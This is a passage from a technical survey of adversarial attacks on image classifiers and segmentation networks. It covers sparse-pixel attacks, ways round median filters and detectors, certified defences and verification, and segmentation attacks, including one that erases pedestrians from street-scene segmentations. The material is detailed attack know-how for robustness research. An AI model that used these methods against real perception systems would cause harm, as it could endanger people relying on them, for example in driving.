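4. Run the network on the result, and keep the new set only if the margin has actually fallen.
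5. After a rejection, don't propose the same pixels again until some other proposal succeeds.

The preferences are weights of the form e^{z/T}, where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. A pixel with z = 2 is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one for additions, where T is 4, and 7.4 times as likely for removals, where T is 1. A stronger preference when adding pixels would be risky because the scores can be most misleading for the highest-ranked pixels. On two robust ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

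The main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet with 50 pixels. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of them. It was significantly stronger on eight and significantly weaker on one. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the settings, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Network | k | Better sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together |
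|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS uses three units per image instead of up to seven. On CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running the ensemble's three members in full. There is still reason to use several attacks, since adding GRS to the ensemble lowers the robust accuracy of sTRADES and XCiT by five points each (last column).

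The acceptance rule matters most. When GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. The gradient's role is less clear on sTRADES. Measurements there suggest that it does not help, yet GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, which the preprint does not explain. Three of the attack's settings were chosen by comparing variants on two of the ImageNet networks, but the final test used separate images. Other groups still need to repeat the results.

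### Scattered pixels and small blocks

Zhong and Liu's results point to a much larger error in the robust accuracies of sAT and sTRADES. They tested small blocks as well as scattered pixels, and sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 46.7% when an attacker could recolour two 3 × 3 blocks. Two such blocks contain at most 18 pixels, so each of these attacks is also a valid 20-pixel attack. The true robust accuracy of sTRADES with 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, which is 15 points below the sparse-AutoAttack figure and well below the GRS figure.

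On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the difference is 51 points. An sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the changes had to lie in two 10 × 10 blocks. Both comparisons assume that the block tests used the same networks and comparable images. This is very likely, because each network's accuracy without attack is the same in both experiments (89.8% for sTRADES and 86.2% for sAT).

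Zhong and Liu interpret the drop as adversarial training failing to protect against unseen types of perturbation. They may be right about the training, but the blocks change no more pixels than the original test allowed, so that test missed a great many adversarial images. One plausible reason is that changes to neighbouring pixels often work only in combination. When a search swaps scattered pixels, finding part of a block brings little improvement, so the search is not guided towards the rest.

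### Filters and detectors

Isolated pixel changes are easy to filter out. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each colour value with the middle one of the nine values in its neighbourhood. If the nine values run from 100 to 108 and an attacker changes the central 104 to 255, the median moves only from 104 to 105. If at most four of the nine values change, the median stays within the range of the unchanged ones.

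The filter can also serve as a detector. *Feature Squeezing* introduced this approach, in which the defender runs the network on both the original and the filtered image and raises an alarm if the predictions differ. But filtering also removes real detail, which is a bigger problem for small images because they contain little of it.

An attacker who knows about the filter can adapt by concentrating the changes. Five white pixels in one neighbourhood turn its median white, and the centre of a 3 × 3 block can survive the filter intact. The attacker can also run Sparse-RS on the filter and network together, because this attack needs only the final scores. If there is a detector, the attacker can add avoiding its alarm as a condition in the search.

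Other detectors check batches of images for signs of an attack instead of looking for suspicious pixels. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. They test whether the network's internal features are unusually spread out and whether those features respond unusually to added noise. To limit the rate of false alarms, they set the alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recomputing the difference. They report detecting perturbations of 4/255 almost every time with batches of only ten images.

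That result is for dense perturbations, and one changed pixel may leave different traces. The test also flags a whole batch without identifying the adversarial images, and a harmless change in the kind of input images can trigger it. Zhou and colleagues report that their detector withstood an attack designed against it, but a stronger adaptive attack could lower the detection rate, just as it could lower robust accuracy.

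### A certificate from hidden pixels

A proof has to cover every permitted change, including those that no attack has found. Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, provides such a proof by hiding most of the image. The defender keeps h of the N pixels at random, hides the rest and classifies the result with the network. The defender repeats this with many random choices of pixels and takes the most common label as the final answer.

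Suppose an attacker changes k pixels. Whenever none of them is among the h visible ones, the network sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its answer is the same. The probability of this is

$$q = \frac{\binom{N-k}{h}}{\binom{N}{h}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{N-h-i}{N-i}$$

The attacker can affect only the remaining share of the votes, Δ = 1 − q. In the worst case, the winning class loses Δ and its closest rival gains Δ. The attacker therefore can't change the answer if the winner leads by more than 2Δ, which is guaranteed if its share of the vote exceeds ½ + Δ. The certificate holds for any colours of the changed pixels, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

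Take a CIFAR-10 image with N = 1,024, h = 50 and k = 5. The product is

$$\frac{974}{1024} \cdot \frac{973}{1023} \cdot \frac{972}{1022} \cdot \frac{971}{1021} \cdot \frac{970}{1020} \approx 0.778$$

so Δ is about 0.222. If "cat" wins 80% of the votes, it keeps at least 57.8% after any five-pixel change, and the answer is certain to remain "cat". With ten changed pixels, Δ rises to 0.395. "Cat" might then keep only 40.5%, so the proof fails, although the label may in fact be safe.

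Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 13 pixels in this example. Keeping 20 pixels instead of 50 would raise the limit to 34, but the network would then have to recognise the cat from 2% of the image. There are too many possible choices of 50 pixels to try them all, so the defender samples some and calculates a lower confidence limit for the winning class's share of the vote. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty. Each classification requires many runs of the network. The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, not to the network's answer on the full image.

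### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verification proves that an ordinary network gives the same answer for every permitted change to one image. The simplest method is to check each possible set of changed pixels separately, allowing those pixels to take any value, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of changed pixels grows. An MNIST image has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six.

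Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, check larger sets of pixels instead. If no change to a given set of 34 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any four of them can either, so one successful check settles all 46,376 sets of four. They therefore need a covering design, which is a collection of large sets, called blocks, with every possible small set inside at least one of them.

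The Fano plane is a well-known small example. It has seven points, A to G, and seven blocks of three points: ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE and CFG. Each of the 21 pairs of points is in one of the blocks, so seven checks can replace 21.

For each block, a fast verifier replaces the network's non-linear steps with straight-line upper and lower bounds and calculates a lower bound on the margin. If that lower bound is positive, the block is safe. If it isn't, the straight-line bounds may just be too loose, so the verifier splits the block into smaller ones and tries again. Once a block has only as many pixels as the attacker may change, an exact but slow solver decides whether it is safe.

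Larger blocks mean fewer checks but more failures. In an example with four changed pixels on a fully connected MNIST network, the fast verifier succeeded on about 94% of blocks of 34 pixels and 66% of blocks of 41. Shapira and colleagues therefore chose a design with 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels over one with fewer than half as many blocks averaging 41. Including the splits, the proof took 659,326 checks and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. On harder tests with five or six changed pixels, their verifier finished 73% of cases within five hours.

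*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can fix the positions of some changed pixels and leave the others free, so it doesn't have to enclose all the changed pixels in one block. For example, it might prove that the label stays the same whenever pixels A and B and any three others change. On MNIST, that one proof covers about 79 million sets of five pixels.

The verifier can prove this without checking each set of pixels separately. Once it has a linear lower bound on the margin, it calculates the most that each pixel could reduce the bound and adds up the largest reductions that the budget allows. If the bound is 1.0 for the original image and the largest reductions are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, changing three pixels leaves a margin of at least 0.25, so the label can't change. With five pixels the bound falls to 0, which is too low to prove robustness, so the verifier has to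 fix another position, which tightens the bounds, or eventually use the exact solver.

With a time limit of 30 minutes per image, Deng and colleagues proved robustness to five changed pixels in 641 of 740 cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The best earlier verifier proved robustness in 375. These cases exclude images for which an attack had already succeeded.

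### The gap between attacks and proofs

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower bound, so together they show how much remains unknown. The results of Deng and colleagues for 100 images and a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons show how quickly that grows:

| Pixels changed | Not broken by a prior attack (upper bound) | Proven robust (lower bound) | Difference |
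|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | 68 | 47 | 21 |
| 6 | 59 | 13 | 46 |

For three pixels, the lower and upper bounds are equal, so the robust accuracy on these images is exactly 91%. For six pixels, it could be between 13% and 59%. A stronger attack might lower the 59% limit, since the upper bounds come from a single minimum-size attack, σ-zero.

Robustness is much harder to prove for colour images and larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested ten images on a network with 4,852 neurons and proved robustness to three changed pixels for four of them. A standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has roughly half a million neurons, and attacks on robust networks of this kind are usually allowed to change up to 20 pixels. For sTRADES at that limit, the block attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 46.7%, but exact verification can't yet prove that it is above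 zero.

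## Attacking every pixel label in semantic segmentation

An attack on a segmentation network may have to change hundreds of thousands of labels with one perturbation, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label. Xie and colleagues showed in 2017 that a barely visible perturbation can still change nearly all the labels they attacked. Getting the same perturbation to work on a second network is much harder, and attacks from 2025 and 2026 have only partly solved that problem.

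### Conflicts between labels

M_n is the margin at pixel n, and g_n is its gradient with respect to the image. A small perturbation δ changes M_n by about g_n · δ. Where the receptive fields of two pixels overlap, both margins depend on some of the same colour values. If g₁ · g₂ is negative, a small step along −g₁ lowers the first margin but raises the second.

Such a conflict slows an attack down but seldom makes it impossible. Some direction lowers both margins unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With many labels, it's enough that the gradients are linearly independent, since the attacker can then produce any combination of small margin changes. This is possible in principle because a colour image has three colour values for every label, but the perturbation required may not be small.

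Overlap can also help the attacker. Neighbouring pixels on the same object tend to have similar gradients, so one change can lower many margins together. Labels are tied even more closely in some networks, such as FCN-32s, the coarsest version of Long and colleagues' network. It computes scores at one point for every 32 × 32 pixels and interpolates between them, so changing a few coarse scores can flip hundreds of labels.

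Metzen and colleagues argue that overlapping receptive fields make the space of successful perturbations "presumably smaller" for segmentation than for image classification. Part of this is certain. Let S_n be the set of permitted perturbations that make pixel n wrong. The set of perturbations that make every pixel wrong is the intersection of all the S_n, so it can't be larger than any one of them.

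The share of perturbations that flip every label depends on how much the sets S_n overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and each S_n contains 99% of the permitted perturbations. If the sets were independent, only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of the perturbations would flip every label, but if the sets were identical, 99% would. The comparison with classification is even less certain, because an image classifier is a different network with its own margins. A small set may also be easy to find if following the gradient leads to it.

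Metzen and colleagues also identify a problem with the usual cross-entropy loss. It keeps falling as the attacker's target label becomes more probable, so pixels that already have that label still contribute to the gradient and can outweigh those that don't. The slope of the loss with respect to the target class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. Suppose 10,000 pixels already have the target label with p = 0.9, and 500 pixels still give it p = 0.1. The slopes add up to 1,000 for the first group and 450 for the second. Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero wherever the target label has a probability above 0.75.

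### Dense Adversary Generation

The attack of Xie and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, deals with finished pixels more simply, by dropping them. It is a white-box attack, and its "targets" are the pixels that it tries to get wrong. (With candidate boxes in place of pixels, the same algorithm attacks object detectors.) It runs as follows:

1. For each image, draw a random rule that assigns every class a different, wrong class. If the rule turns dog into train, every dog pixel in the image aims for "train".
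2. Find the active set, which contains the pixels that the network still labels correctly.
3. For each active pixel, take the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the true class's score, and add up the results.
4. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, and add it to the image.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations.

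In symbols, let f_c(X, t_n) be the logit of class c at pixel t_n in image X, l_n the true class and l′_n the assigned wrong one. The attack tries to lower the summed score difference

$$L = \sum_n \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right]$$

and its step at iteration m, where T_m is the active set, is

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in T_m} \left[ \nabla f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n) \right], \qquad r'_m = \frac{0.5}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m$$

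DAG uses the assigned wrong class only to choose the direction of the perturbation. It drops a pixel from the active set as soon as any wrong class has the highest score, so it is in effect an untargeted attack. Giving all pixels of a class the same wrong class probably reduces conflict between neighbouring pixels, because the attack then pushes those on the same object towards the same label.

Unlike projected gradient descent, DAG does not limit the size of the perturbation. In theory, 200 steps of half a level could move a colour value by 100 levels. The perturbation stays small only if the labels flip early, so a fair account of the attack needs to report both the damage to the segmentation and the size of the perturbation.

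### One step on three pixels

In this example, an image has three pixels with one brightness value each. The attack tries to change the labels of pixels 1 and 2 from "dog", their true class, to "train", and the label of pixel 3 from "person", its true class, to "dog". The score difference is the true class's score minus the wrong class's, so a negative value means the pixel is mislabeled. The gradient column shows how much adding one level of brightness to each of the three pixels helps the wrong class.

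| Pixel | Score difference before | Gradient | Score difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | (0.5, 0.1, −0.2) | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (0.3, 0.3, −0.2) | −0.075 |
| 3 | −0.25 | (−0.4, 0, 0.4) | 0.05 |

Pixel 3 is already wrong, so only pixels 1 and 2 are active. Their gradients add up to (0.8, 0.4, −0.4). Multiplying by 0.5/0.8 gives the step (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). The step lowers pixel 1's difference by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.325. It lowers pixel 2's difference by 0.275, which flips pixel 2's label.

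The same step raises pixel 3's difference by 0.3, which makes its label correct again. This can happen because DAG ignores a pixel once its label is wrong. DAG recomputes the active set at every iteration, so pixel 3 returns to it in the next one. The gradients for the active pixels, 1 and 3, then largely cancel, leaving a sum of (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). But if the gradients stay the same, making all three original pixels brighter by two levels would make every label wrong, with differences of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.25.

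### Results on PASCAL VOC

Xie and colleagues attacked fully convolutional networks built on AlexNet and VGG16, using two versions of each that were trained on different training sets. They used 736 validation images from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes and a background class. As a control, they randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image.

| Network (number of training images) | mIoU without attack | mIoU under DAG | mIoU with shuffled perturbation |
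|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-AlexNet (9,610) | 48.04% | 3.98% | 48.04% |
| FCN-AlexNet (10,582) | 48.92% | 3.98% | 48.91% |
| FCN-VGG (9,610) | 65.49% | 4.09% | 65.47% |
| FCN-VGG (10,582) | 67.09% | 4.18% | 67.08% |

Shuffling the changes keeps their sizes but destroys their pattern, and almost all of the damage disappears. The networks therefore tolerate this amount of noise, and the attack works because of how it arranges the changes.

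Xie and colleagues left all true background pixels out of the attack to simplify the implementation, so the low mIoU doesn't mean that 96% of the pixels were wrong. If the IoU of all 20 object classes fell to zero, mIoU would be the background's IoU divided by 21, which is at most 4.76%. Values of 3.98 to 4.18% would then correspond to a background IoU of 84 to 88%. The attack seems to have made the object labels wrong while leaving most of the background labels correct. Pixel accuracy may have stayed fairly high, since background fills much of a typical photograph.

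The perturbations were also very small. Their root-mean-square size was 0.0025 to 0.0030 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 0.4 of a level for each colour value on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. Such a file stores only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would erase every change smaller than half a level. Xie and colleagues describe clipping the values to the permitted range but not rounding them, and rounding might weaken the attack.

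These results weaken the argument that a smaller space of successful perturbations makes the attack harder in practice. DAG needed an average of 31.78 iterations for FCN-AlexNet and 54.02 for FCN-VGG, and fewer than 1% of images still had correctly labelled target pixels at the iteration limit. Plain gradient steps found small successful perturbations for nearly every image, however small the space was. The task was easier than flipping every label, though, because the attack skipped the background and counted any wrong class as a success.

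### Houdini: a stand-in for the task's own score

DAG lowers score differences, but the usual measure of damage is mIoU. An attacker can't follow the gradient of mIoU directly, because it depends only on the final labels. It stays constant while the scores shift and jumps when a label flips. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, replace such a score with a smooth stand-in:

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\left[\, g(x, y) - g(x, \hat{y}) < \gamma \,\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

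g(x, y) is the network's score for the true output y, ŷ is the output it predicts, and ℓ is the task loss, such as one minus the IoU. The first factor is the probability that a random number γ from a standard normal distribution exceeds the score difference g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). It equals 0.5 when the two outputs tie and approaches 1 as the wrong output's lead grows. With a task loss of 0.6, the stand-in is 0.30 at a tie and about 0.59 when the wrong output leads by 2. The stand-in never exceeds the task loss but approaches it as the lead grows.

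If the prediction is still correct, ŷ equals y and the task loss is zero, so there is nothing to follow. For untargeted attacks, Cisse and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative output such as the second-highest scorer. With δg for the score difference, the gradient with respect to the two scores has size

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\delta g^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

The attacker uses a gradient that raises the wrong output's score and lowers the true one's. Passing this gradient back through the network to the image takes no more computation than using the ordinary training loss.

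For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, a convolutional network, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They compared Houdini with an attack on the training loss and measured the root-mean-square size of the perturbations:

| Attack | Size when mIoU has changed by half, training loss | Size when mIoU has changed by half, Houdini | Size at the end of the run, training loss | Size at the end of the run, Houdini |
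|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini halved the mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller. It had no advantage in targeted attacks that ran until they converged or reached 300 iterations. The comparison at the end of the run is hard to interpret because the results include the size of each perturbation but not the mIoU it reached.

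The gain may not come from targeting mIoU. If the formula covers the whole label map, the task loss only multiplies the gradient by a single number, which has no effect once the attacker rescales each step to a fixed length, as Cisse and colleagues do in a similar experiment on human poses. If the formula applies to each pixel separately, the exponential factor matters more, because it gives a pixel with tied scores 90 times the weight of one with a score difference of 3. The attack then concentrates on labels that are about to flip. Later attacks weight pixels for similar reasons. A comparison with DAG, which also uses raw score differences, would have helped separate these effects.

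The targeted attacks are also relevant to how the labels constrain each other. Forcing the network to produce one particular label map took a final perturbation three to four times as large as an untargeted attack, although these perturbations weren't the smallest that would have worked. This difference would be expected if stricter requirements on many coupled labels leave fewer solutions near the image.

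### From one segmentation network to another

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on a substitute network, called a surrogate. Xie and colleagues tested their perturbations on other networks, including two versions of DeepLab, another convolutional design. One version used VGG16 as its encoder, the part that turns an image into features, and the other used ResNet-101. The table gives the mIoU remaining after the attack.

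| Perturbation made on | FCN-VGG (9,610) | FCN-VGG (10,582) | DeepLab, VGG16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.49% | 67.09% | 70.72% | 76.11% |
| FCN-AlexNet | 64.82% | 66.54% | 70.18% | 75.45% |
| FCN-VGG | 4.09% | 16.36% | 45.16% | 73.98% |
| Sum of both perturbations | 4.23% | 17.59% | 43.95% | 73.26% |

The FCN-VGG perturbation lowered the mIoU of the VGG-based DeepLab by more than 25 points, but that of the ResNet-101 version by only about two. Adding the AlexNet perturbation made little difference. On the ResNet-101 version, the AlexNet perturbation alone lowered mIoU by 0.66 points, the FCN-VGG perturbation alone by 2.13, and both together by 2.85, close to the sum of their separate effects.

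Part of the weakness comes from DAG's stopping rule. The attack stops once the labels flip on the surrogate, so the perturbation is only as large as needed to fool that network. Attacks in later experiments can change every colour value by up to 8/255, and they use more of that allowance.

Even with larger perturbations, a shared encoder matters more for transfer than a shared segmentation design. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four convolutional designs with three encoders each on PASCAL VOC. A perturbation made on an FCN with a ResNet-50 encoder reduced DeepLabV3+ with the same encoder from 71.30% to 2.31%. One made on an FCN with a MobileNet encoder left an FCN with ResNet-50 at 20.75%, despite the shared design. Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate has little impact, but their results support this only for the surrogate's design.

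### Overfitting to the surrogate

The attacks that most damage the surrogate, the model they were made on, aren't the ones that transfer best to other models. In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and Shin (2025) made perturbations on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder and tested them on PSPNet with a ResNet-101 encoder, which has an mIoU of 78.39% on PASCAL VOC without attack.

| Attack | mIoU on the surrogate | mIoU on the ResNet-101 version |
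|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 7.72% | 54.73% |
| CosPGD | 1.84% | 56.63% |
| RP-PGD | 0.38% | 63.80% |
| NI-FGSM | 7.71% | 33.49% |
| FSPGD | 3.39% | 22.24% |

CosPGD and RP-PGD are segmentation attacks that work on the network's final outputs. NI-FGSM, which comes from image classification, adds momentum, so each step carries over part of the earlier steps. This smooths out changes in direction that may be specific to the surrogate, the model used to compute the attack. NI-FGSM transfers much better to other models, although it does no more damage to the surrogate itself.

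Park and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the way segmentation networks represent repeated objects. Separate cars in a street scene have very similar internal features, so an attack on the final outputs tends to repeat the same perturbation around each car. Their attack, FSPGD, uses a two-part loss computed on features from the middle of the encoder. The first part pushes features at different locations apart if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 in the clean image. The second pushes the features at each location away from their clean values. Over 20 steps, the weight shifts steadily from the first part to the second.

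The explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues' own tests suggest it's incomplete. Pushing features away from their clean values works well alone, but separating similar features is weak alone and helps only when combined with the gradual shift in weights. They also chose the encoder layers by how well the attacks transferred on average. An attacker without access to the target network couldn't do this, so the reported figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

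Park and colleagues include DAG as a baseline, but it lowered the mIoU of PSPNet, its own surrogate, only from 80.22% to 65.82%, far from the near-total failures of 2017. They ran the attacks for 20 steps, whereas DAG had needed 54 on average for FCN-VGG, so it probably stopped too early. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well a completed DAG attack would transfer.

*SegTrans* targets context instead. Song and colleagues argue that segmentation networks use the surroundings to correct the labels of an attacked object. A rider, for example, helps the network recognise the motorcycle underneath, an effect they call tight coupling. Their attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. It repeats this five times per step and combines the gradients, so the perturbation can't rely on one complete scene. They report that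 attacks succeed more often after they remove the background. This suggests that context helps protect the object, although a black background may also lower the network's confidence before any attack.

*SegTrans* transferred attacks from an FCN with ResNet-50 to DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101, lowering the latter's mIoU on PASCAL VOC from 75.62% to 13.02%. Song and colleagues report this drop of 62.60 percentage points as an "attack success rate" of 62.60%, although it does not measure the share of attacks that succeeded. Projected gradient descent lowered mIoU by 37.93 points and a momentum attack lowered it by 51.10.

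All the attacks had the same limit of 8/255, but their perturbations differed in size. Song and colleagues give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels for *SegTrans* and 37.7 for projected gradient descent, which correspond to typical changes of about 7.5/255 and 3.3/255. Some of *SegTrans*'s advantage over projected gradient descent therefore comes from making larger changes. The momentum attack is a fairer comparison, with typical changes of about 6.2/255, and *SegTrans* still beats it by 11.5 points.

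### Transfer to and from transformers

All the targets in *SegTrans* are convolutional. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) also tests two transformers, SegFormer and SETR. Its method, BMAT, first adjusts a temporary copy of the surrogate's weights to resist the perturbation, while adjusting the perturbation to overcome that resistance. BMAT uses this process to learn a good starting point, then runs an ordinary attack from there on the original surrogate. The table shows the remaining mIoU on Cityscapes.

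| Surrogate and target | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Momentum attack | BMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN to DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 79.09% | 3.52% | 3.55% | 2.81% |
| FCN to DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 80.20% | 8.09% | 6.52% | 5.30% |
| FCN to SegFormer | 76.54% | 33.96% | 27.81% | 26.58% |
| FCN to SETR | 78.10% | 42.09% | 38.75% | 38.35% |
| SegFormer to DeepLabv3, ResNet-50 | 79.09% | 30.49% | 21.28% | 10.25% |
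| SegFormer to SETR | 78.10% | 43.16% | 38.95% | 37.52% |

Even projected gradient descent now transfers almost completely between convolutional networks on this dataset. When the same attack transfers from the FCN to a transformer, the transformer keeps about half its original mIoU, and BMAT improves on a simple momentum attack by about one point or less. With DeepLabv3 as the surrogate, that improvement is about 4.5 points on SegFormer but still less than one on SETR. BMAT helps far more when attacks transfer from SegFormer to convolutional networks.

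How well a perturbation transfers seems to depend on how closely the two encoders resemble each other, not just on whether one is a convolutional network and the other a transformer. This fits the ResNet and VGG results. SETR resists perturbations made on SegFormer about as well as those made on an FCN, although SETR and SegFormer are both transformers. Park and colleagues found something similar on Cityscapes when they tested SegFormer on perturbations made on Mask2Former, another transformer. Projected gradient descent lowered SegFormer's mIoU only from 60.58% to 49.30%, and FSPGD lowered it to 36.87%.

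The dataset also has a large effect on transfer. With the same two versions of PSPNet and the same limit, the score after projected gradient descent was 54.73% on PASCAL VOC but 18.80% on Cityscapes, where the clean score was 65.65%. The transfer rate on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

Architecture may also affect how far an attack's effects spread within an image. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that adversarial patches have mostly local effects in convolutional networks, unlike in transformers. Attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly, which would explain the difference.

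Attackers can include a transformer among the models they use to build the attack, but so far this has helped mainly against that same transformer. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept DeepLabv3 as the surrogate and used a second model to guide BMAT's starting point. When SegFormer was the guide, its mIoU fell to 12.32%, compared with about 30% when the guide was convolutional. SETR, which the attack had not used, still had an mIoU of 41.86%.

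## Attacks that impose a chosen segmentation, and one perturbation for many images

An attacker who only wants a wrong segmentation can accept any label map that differs from the true one. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) point out in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* that the result is often so badly damaged that the attack is easy to spot. To hide a pedestrian from a driving system, the attacker needs a particular wrong map that shows the same street without the pedestrian. This map gives a target label for every pixel, and for most pixels the target is the label that the network already gives.

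### Removing people from street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tried to remove every person from a network's segmentations of the Cityscapes validation images. The FCN-8 network they attacked, a finer version of Long and colleagues' design, had an IoU of 55.5%. For each image, they built the target map from the network's prediction, not from the true labels. They gave each person pixel the label of the nearest pixel outside the person class and left all other labels unchanged.

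Here is the rule on an image of 4 × 4 pixels, where B is building, R is road and P is person:

| Row | Predicted labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B B B | B B B B |
| 2 | P P B B | B B B B |
| 3 | P P B B | B B B B |
| 4 | P P R R | R R R R |

The person pixel in the bottom left corner is two columns from the nearest road pixel, a squared distance of 4. The nearest building pixel is two columns across and one row up, a squared distance of 5, so its target label is "road". The filled map looks like an ordinary street. But the rule only copies visible neighbours, so if these people were standing in front of a parked car, the target map would show building and road instead of the car.

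The attack uses targeted projected gradient descent, with steps of one brightness level and a limit of ε levels on the 0 to 255 scale. It takes about 12 steps when ε is 10. With ε at about 10, it hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others.

A person pixel counts as hidden if its label changes to anything else. In the 4 × 4 example, turning all six person pixels into "sky" would score 100%, although the map would look absurd. So the score doesn't measure how well the nearest-label filling worked, though the example Fischer and colleagues show has a plausible background where the people were.

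Fischer and colleagues also kept only the part of each perturbation that lay on person pixels. In their example, this still hid most of the person pixels. At small ε, the restricted noise preserved the background but hid fewer people than the full perturbation did, a difference that disappeared at larger ε. They conclude that the noise on the people is especially important. The test probably understates what such local noise can do, because they computed each perturbation for the whole image before cutting it down.

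### Static and dynamic targets

The same four researchers (Metzen and colleagues) then looked for a single perturbation that would work on every image. They define two kinds of target. A static target is one fixed label map that the network should output for every image. It would suit an attack on a fixed surveillance camera, such as one by burglars who want the system to keep showing an empty shop. It would be useless on a moving car, because the segmented scene would stay the same as the car moved.

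A dynamic target follows the scene. It keeps the network's prediction for each image but removes one class and fills the gap with the nearest-label rule. The attacker now has two aims, to hide the class and to leave everything else alone, and a weight ω sets the balance between them:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\left[\omega \sum_{i \in I_o} J_i + (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in I_{bg}} J_i\right]$$

Here J_i is the cross-entropy loss at pixel i with respect to its target label, I is the set of all pixels, I_o contains the pixels predicted as the class to hide, and I_bg contains the rest. With ω = 1 the attack only hides that class, and with ω = 0 it only preserves the background.

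Metzen and colleagues settled on ω = 0.9999 and justify a value close to 1 by the small number of pedestrian pixels, but that reason supports a smaller ω. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, ω = 0.99 already gives pedestrian and background pixels equal total weight, and ω = 0.9999 gives the pedestrian pixels about 100 times the total weight of the background.

Setting the loss to zero wherever the target label has a probability above 0.75 shifts the attack further toward hiding pedestrians. Background pixels start with their target label, so those above the threshold add nothing to the loss until the perturbation lowers their probability. The attack therefore mostly hides pedestrians in its first steps and corrects the background later.

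### Making one perturbation fit many images

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works when added to many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the original algorithm, which goes through training images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that makes it succeed there, then projects the sum back to the permitted size. This can work because decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations, so a few directions cross many of them.

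That algorithm accepts any wrong class. Metzen and colleagues wanted a chosen output, so they average the gradients of the targeted loss over all m training images and take one step for all of them together:

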